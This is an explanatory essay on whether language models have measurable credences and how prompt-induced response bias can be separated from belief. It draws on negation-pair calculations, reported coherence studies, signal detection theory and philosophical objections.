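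### Asking about a claim and its negation

Logic offers an assumption that needs neither fillers nor labels. A model with a credence of p in a claim q should have a credence of 1 − p in its negation, so the two log-odds should be equal in size and opposite in sign. Write l for the log-odds of the credence in q, and suppose that the prompt adds the same bias b to "yes" for both claims:

s(q) = l + b

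s(not-q) = −l + b

Adding the equations cancels the credence, and subtracting them cancels the bias:

b = ½ [s(q) + s(not-q)]

l = ½ [s(q) − s(not-q)]

Here is the calculation for two invented claims under the same prompt.

| Claim | s(q) | s(not-q) | Bias b | Log-odds l | Credence in q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| q₁ | 2.0 | −1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.82 |
| q₂ | 0.3 | 2.1 | 1.2 | −0.9 | 0.29 |

The model answers "yes" to both q₂ and its negation. Its score of 0.3 for q₂ alone would suggest a credence of 0.57, but its much higher score for the negation suggests it leans against q₂. The bias is 0.5 for one claim and 1.2 for the other, so it is not a constant offset. This test needs only one prompt, compared with two for the difference test.

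However, it relies on the bias being equal for a claim and its negation. In general, the bias can have a part e that is the same for both and a part o that changes sign:

bias on q = e + o, bias on not-q = e − o

½ [s(q) + s(not-q)] = e

½ [s(q) − s(not-q)] = l + o

The calculation counts any part of the bias that changes sign between a statement and its denial as credence. For example, a model might favor statements that sound familiar, which would raise its score for "Sydney is the capital of Australia" by 1 and lower its score for the denial by 1. If l and e are both 0.5, the scores are 2.0 and −1.0, exactly as for q₁, and the calculation gives a credence of 0.82 instead of the true 0.62. A slope causes a similar error because it multiplies l and remains in the difference between the scores. With a slope of 0.5, a true credence of 0.82 would appear as 0.68.

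The calculation also assumes that the model's credences are coherent, meaning that they obey the rules of probability. A model with no response bias could have a credence of 0.88 in q₁ and 0.27 in its negation. Its scores would again be 2.0 and −1.0, and the calculation would yield a bias of 0.5 that is actually due to incoherence.

### Pairs measured on real models

Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, measured 480 such pairs of questions. They used 100 pairs of sentences for an entailment task and 60 medical research questions with passages from the studies. Each item had three possible labels, exactly one of which applied. For every label, they asked "Is it true that the label is X?" and "Is it true that the label is not X?". They tested Jev, a closed model that returns a probability instead of text, and the open model Qwen3.8-27B. For Qwen, they recorded both the probabilities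 of "yes" and "no" as the next token and the probabilities it wrote when asked for them.

| System | Average distance of the two "yes" probabilities' sum from 1 | Average sum minus 1 | "Yes" to both | "No" to both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.064 | +0.054 | 31 | 1 |
| Qwen, token probabilities | 0.293 | −0.264 | 4 | 196 |
| Qwen, written probabilities | 0.122 | +0.054 | 47 | 10 |

In log-odds, the sum of the two scores in a pair had an average absolute value of 0.41 for Jev and 2.15 for Qwen's token probabilities. The bias b is half of this sum, so its average size was about 0.2 for Jev and 1.1 for Qwen. The figure for Qwen is less certain because 18% of its answers were at the limits of 0.01 and 0.99 that Li and colleagues set.

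The label "entailment" shows how much a large bias can affect the estimated credence. Qwen's average token probability of "yes" was 0.11 for the claim that this label applied and 0.42 for its negation. The claim alone suggests a credence of 0.11, and the negation alone suggests 0.58. Treating the two averages as a single pair gives a bias of −1.2 and a credence of 0.29.

A constant offset would move every pair's sum away from 1 in the same direction, so the average distance from 1 would equal the size of the average signed difference. For Qwen's written probabilities, the average distance was 0.122 and the size of the average signed difference was 0.054, so many pairs must have missed in opposite directions. The two figures were much closer for its token probabilities (0.293 and 0.264). Li and colleagues conclude that neither set of deviations is a constant offset.

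Jev's bias also varied with its confidence. It averaged 0.32 in log-odds when Jev gave a claim a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, but 0.12 when the probability was at most 0.1 or at least 0.9. A constant offset would make these averages equal. The figures combine two datasets and six labels, so some of the difference could come from offsets that vary by domain or label. Random variation explains little of the bias, since Jev's violations were about five times as large as those that variation between its answers to identical requests would produce.

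The three labels provide another check. Exactly one applies to each item, so a coherent model's credences in them always average 1/3, and its credences in their negations average 2/3. In an exploratory analysis of the medical questions, Jev's probabilities averaged 0.050 too high for the claims and 0.029 too low for the negations. Because most of this bias changed sign under negation, the two errors add up to only 0.021, and a method that used only negation pairs would have counted most of the bias as credence. On the entailment items, both averages were too high, by 0.045 for the claims and 0.029 for the negations, so most of the bias would have shown up in the pairs.

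This check can miss a bias too. A bias that raised the probability of "entailment" and lowered that of "neutral" by the same amount would leave the average at 1/3. Checking further logical relations between questions can expose more of the bias, but a bias that satisfies all of them produces a coherent set of probabilities, and the answers would not distinguish it from a real difference in what the model believes.

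The estimate also depends on the wording of the negation. When three labels are possible, "not X" means the same as "either Y or Z", but Jev's probabilities for the two wordings differed by 0.060 on average. Using "either Y or Z" as the negation reduced Jev's average signed difference from +0.054 to +0.004. Even for a single model and question, the bias can have opposite signs in token probabilities and written probabilities, as it did for Qwen.

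An earlier paper, *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs* (Freedman and Toni, 2025), also found that the models of the time lacked coherent probabilistic beliefs, using several established ways of measuring uncertainty on claims whose truth is unsettled. Coherence varies between models, though. Li and colleagues cite a comparison with human judges in which GPT-5's probabilities for a claim and its negation added up to almost exactly 1. That rules out most of the bias that shifts both probabilities equally in the same direction, but not bias that raises one and lowers the other by the same amount.

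### The same ambiguity in psychology

Psychologists face a similar problem when they ask whether a person sees something differently or only answers differently. *Signal detection theory* describes a person's yes-no judgments with d′, which measures how well the answers separate two kinds of stimulus, and the criterion c, which measures the overall tendency toward one answer. A change in c alone can reflect a change in perception, as Witt, Taylor and colleagues (2015) explain in *Signal detection measures cannot distinguish perceptual biases from response biases*, though many researchers have assumed that it means perception has stayed the same.

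One simulation used the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which a line looks longer when the tails at its ends point outward and shorter when they point inward. Simulated observers judged whether lines of 5 and 7 cm were "long", using a threshold of 6 cm. Suppose outward tails make both lines look 0.8 cm longer. With random variation (standard deviation 1.2 cm), an observer would call 93% of the longer lines and 43% of the shorter ones "long", compared with 80% and 20% without the tails. Now suppose the lines look the same as they did without the tails, but the observer lowers the threshold to 5.2 cm. The percentages are again 93% and 43%. In both cases, the bias measure c changes and the sensitivity measure d′ does not.

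A prompt can add a constant offset to a model's scores in two ways. Extra positive demonstrations might lead the model to expect more positive reviews, which would change its credence and add a constant to every review's log-odds. A preference for the word "Positive" could add the same constant without changing the model's credence. Finding a constant offset would therefore not show that the prompt affects only the model's answers and not its credence.

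People's tendency to answer "yes" regardless of the question shows that a response can differ from a belief. Bhatt and Ivanova discuss two explanations, social pressure to agree and habits picked up from the language people hear. Someone who says "yes" for either reason need not believe the claim. Because language models don't lean consistently toward "yes", Bhatt and Ivanova infer that the human tendency is mainly social. But they count a model's answers, and a lean in those answers could come from the model's expectations or from a preference for a word.

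Witt and colleagues describe a kind of experiment that can separate perceptual bias from response bias by including some trials with no stimulus. A perceptual bias affects only the trials with a stimulus, whereas a response bias affects both kinds. For a language model, a content-free input such as "N/A" seems to be the equivalent of a trial with no stimulus. If a prompt changed only how the model read the words of a review, the score for "N/A" would stay the same. But this test requires a filler that the model treats as empty, and models often don't treat "N/A" that way. Even an ideal filler couldn't separate a preference for the word "Positive" from a changed expectation about reviews, because both would raise the filler's score.

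When no such experiment is possible, they recommend combining different kinds of measurement, such as indirect measures, actions and brain imaging. For a language model, the corresponding evidence would include its decisions and the activity inside its network.

### One credence behind many answers

One view is that a model has a single credence in each claim, and that its answers reflect that credence with different distortions. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether this assumption helps predict what models do. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher average result. They used 16 prompts for each case, some asking for a probability, in numbers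 or on a scale, and others for a decision, such as whether to accept a bet.

They assumed that one hidden number z between 0 and 1 lay behind all 16 answers to a case. For each yes-no decision j, the formula was

log-odds of answering "yes" = α_j + β_j log [z / (1 − z)]

with a positive slope β_j. This is the hypothesis of an offset and a slope for each prompt, with z as the credence. They fitted the formula on some cases, then used a model's answers to some of the prompts on new cases to predict its answers to the others. For the most capable models, the predictions put between 80% and 95% of pairs of cases in the right order, compared with 50% by chance. Less capable models were much harder to predict. Allowing two hidden numbers, or a curved relation in place of a straight line, brought no detectable improvement.

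This is good evidence that capable models' answers share a common component, and that offsets and positive slopes describe much of how prompts alter it. It is weaker evidence that prompts have no other effect. Smolin and Wilder collected one randomly sampled answer to each prompt for each case, so an effect specific to one prompt and one case would have looked like random variation.

The scale of z also depends on the assumption that the probability a model writes down equals z on average. If every written probability were too high by 1 in log-odds, z would be too high by the same amount, the offsets α_j would adjust, and the predictions would be identical. Any bias that the reports and decisions share would likewise become part of z. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a single number could encode any behavior if the formulas were flexible enough, so successful prediction is informative only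 because they restricted the formulas.

Comparisons between prompts are safer. Smolin and Wilder described the same decision as a probability threshold, as a cost for each kind of error and as a bet. For example, a threshold of 33.3% is equivalent to a bet that wins two points if the event happens and loses one if it doesn't. Weaker models often needed a higher z to accept the bet than to act on the equivalent threshold. A shift in the scale of z would move both cutoffs by the same amount in log-odds, so it can't explain the gap. For the strongest models, such gaps largely disappeared, and a single written probability gave over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other answers combined.

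If a prompt's bias is an offset, with or without a slope, the model's answers still fit well with the idea of a single underlying credence for each claim. All prompts rank the claims in the same order, and one can convert answers from one prompt to another. The more the bias depends on the input, the less well answers to one prompt predict answers to the others. If most of the variation were of this kind, a single credence for each claim would predict little, and there would be less reason to believe it exists.

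### Credences that belong to a prompt

Another view is that the text in a model's context helps determine what it believes, so a credence belongs to the model and its prompt together. Smolin and Wilder tested this idea on Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. They had each model reason about a case five separate times without asking it to settle on a number. After each piece of reasoning, they asked several times for a probability. On average, about half of the variation in a model's answers to the same case depended on which piece of reasoning came before. Yet answers that followed one piece of reasoning helped predict those that followed another. The models' opinions therefore depended partly on what they had just written and partly on something that stayed the same.

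If credences exist only relative to a prompt, there is no underlying credence s*(x). The apparent bias is then a difference between the model's credences under two prompts, and neither set needs correcting unless it is inaccurate. A constant offset would mean that the model weighs the evidence in the same way under both prompts but starts from different odds, like two doctors who read scans alike but expect different rates of disease. An input-dependent difference would mean that the model weighs some of the evidence differently under each prompt, so subtracting one number couldn't convert one set of credences into the other.

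*Are language models rational?* (2024) defines a model's strength of belief by its next-token probabilities alone, and argues that norms of coherence apply to some language models but not to others. On that definition, a prompt that changes the probabilities would seem to change the belief too, unless one averages over prompts.

Credences that are relative to a prompt can still be incoherent. Qwen often rejected both a claim and its negation, as measured by its token probabilities, even though the instructions, the definitions and the text in question were the same. Those probabilities can't be a coherent set of credences even for that one prompt context. A defender of prompt-relative credences could reply that adding "not" changes the prompt, so the two answers belong to different sets of credences. But then no contradiction between answers to different questions could count against the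 view.

### Whether output probabilities are credences at all

Keeling and Street are more skeptical. They accept that researchers usually mean it literally when they say a model is 75% confident, and they consider it plausible that models have credences. But they find the evidence inconclusive and doubt that the usual methods would measure such credences correctly. Their main objection is that a model assigns probabilities to tokens, not to the propositions that credences are about. Some rule has to connect the two, and they examine three candidates using the question "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?"

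Equating the credence with the probability of the token "Yes" leaves out other words that affirm the claim, such as "yes", "sure" and "absolutely". Adding up the probabilities of all such words still leaves the totals for "yes" and "no" short of 1, because the model also gives some probability to irrelevant words such as "triangle". One can divide the "yes" total by the sum of the two totals, as label log-odds do with one word per answer. Keeling and Street object that this ignores words such as "probably" and "unsure", which also express an opinion. They see no obvious way to combine a probability of 70% for "Yes" and 12% for "probably" into one credence.

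The temperature used to generate text causes another difficulty. It is a number T that divides every logit before the softmax, which gives the label log-odds a slope of 1/T. Log-odds of 1.5 correspond to a probability of 0.82 at T = 1, 0.95 at T = 0.5 and 0.68 at T = 2, so estimating a credence by counting sampled answers would give a different result at each temperature. Keeling and Street suggest using the value from training, usually 1, which fixes the slope by convention, but they see no established reason why the resulting frequencies should match the model's credence.

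Prompt-induced bias bears most directly on their last objection. A model can give different probabilities for "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?", although the questions mean the same thing. Any rule that takes the credence from one wording favors that wording arbitrarily. If the wordings differed only by a constant offset in log-odds, this objection would be somewhat weaker, because the ratio of the odds of any two claims would be the same under every wording. Researchers would then have a stable quantity to explain, though not proof that it was a credence. If the bias depended on the input, a change of wording could even reverse which of two claims the model rated more probable, and the objection would be stronger.

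*Still no lie detector for language models* (2025) is more optimistic about settling the matter by experiment. It rejects several arguments that language models cannot have beliefs and treats the question as empirical. Smolin and Wilder offer empirical evidence in the form of predictions, but concede that a skeptic could accept all their results and still deny that models believe anything. Keeling and Street are concerned with internal states that cause behavior, and good predictions alone do not establish that such states exist.

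*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2025) proposes four criteria for calling a model's internal state a representation of belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Coherence can't separate a credence from a bias that obeys the rules of probability, and accuracy would count against a false belief even if the model really held it. The use criterion, which requires that the model use the representation, may help more with prompt-induced bias. A changed credence should affect both yes/no answers and decisions about the same claim whose options have other names, whereas a preference for the word "yes" should affect only answers that contain it.
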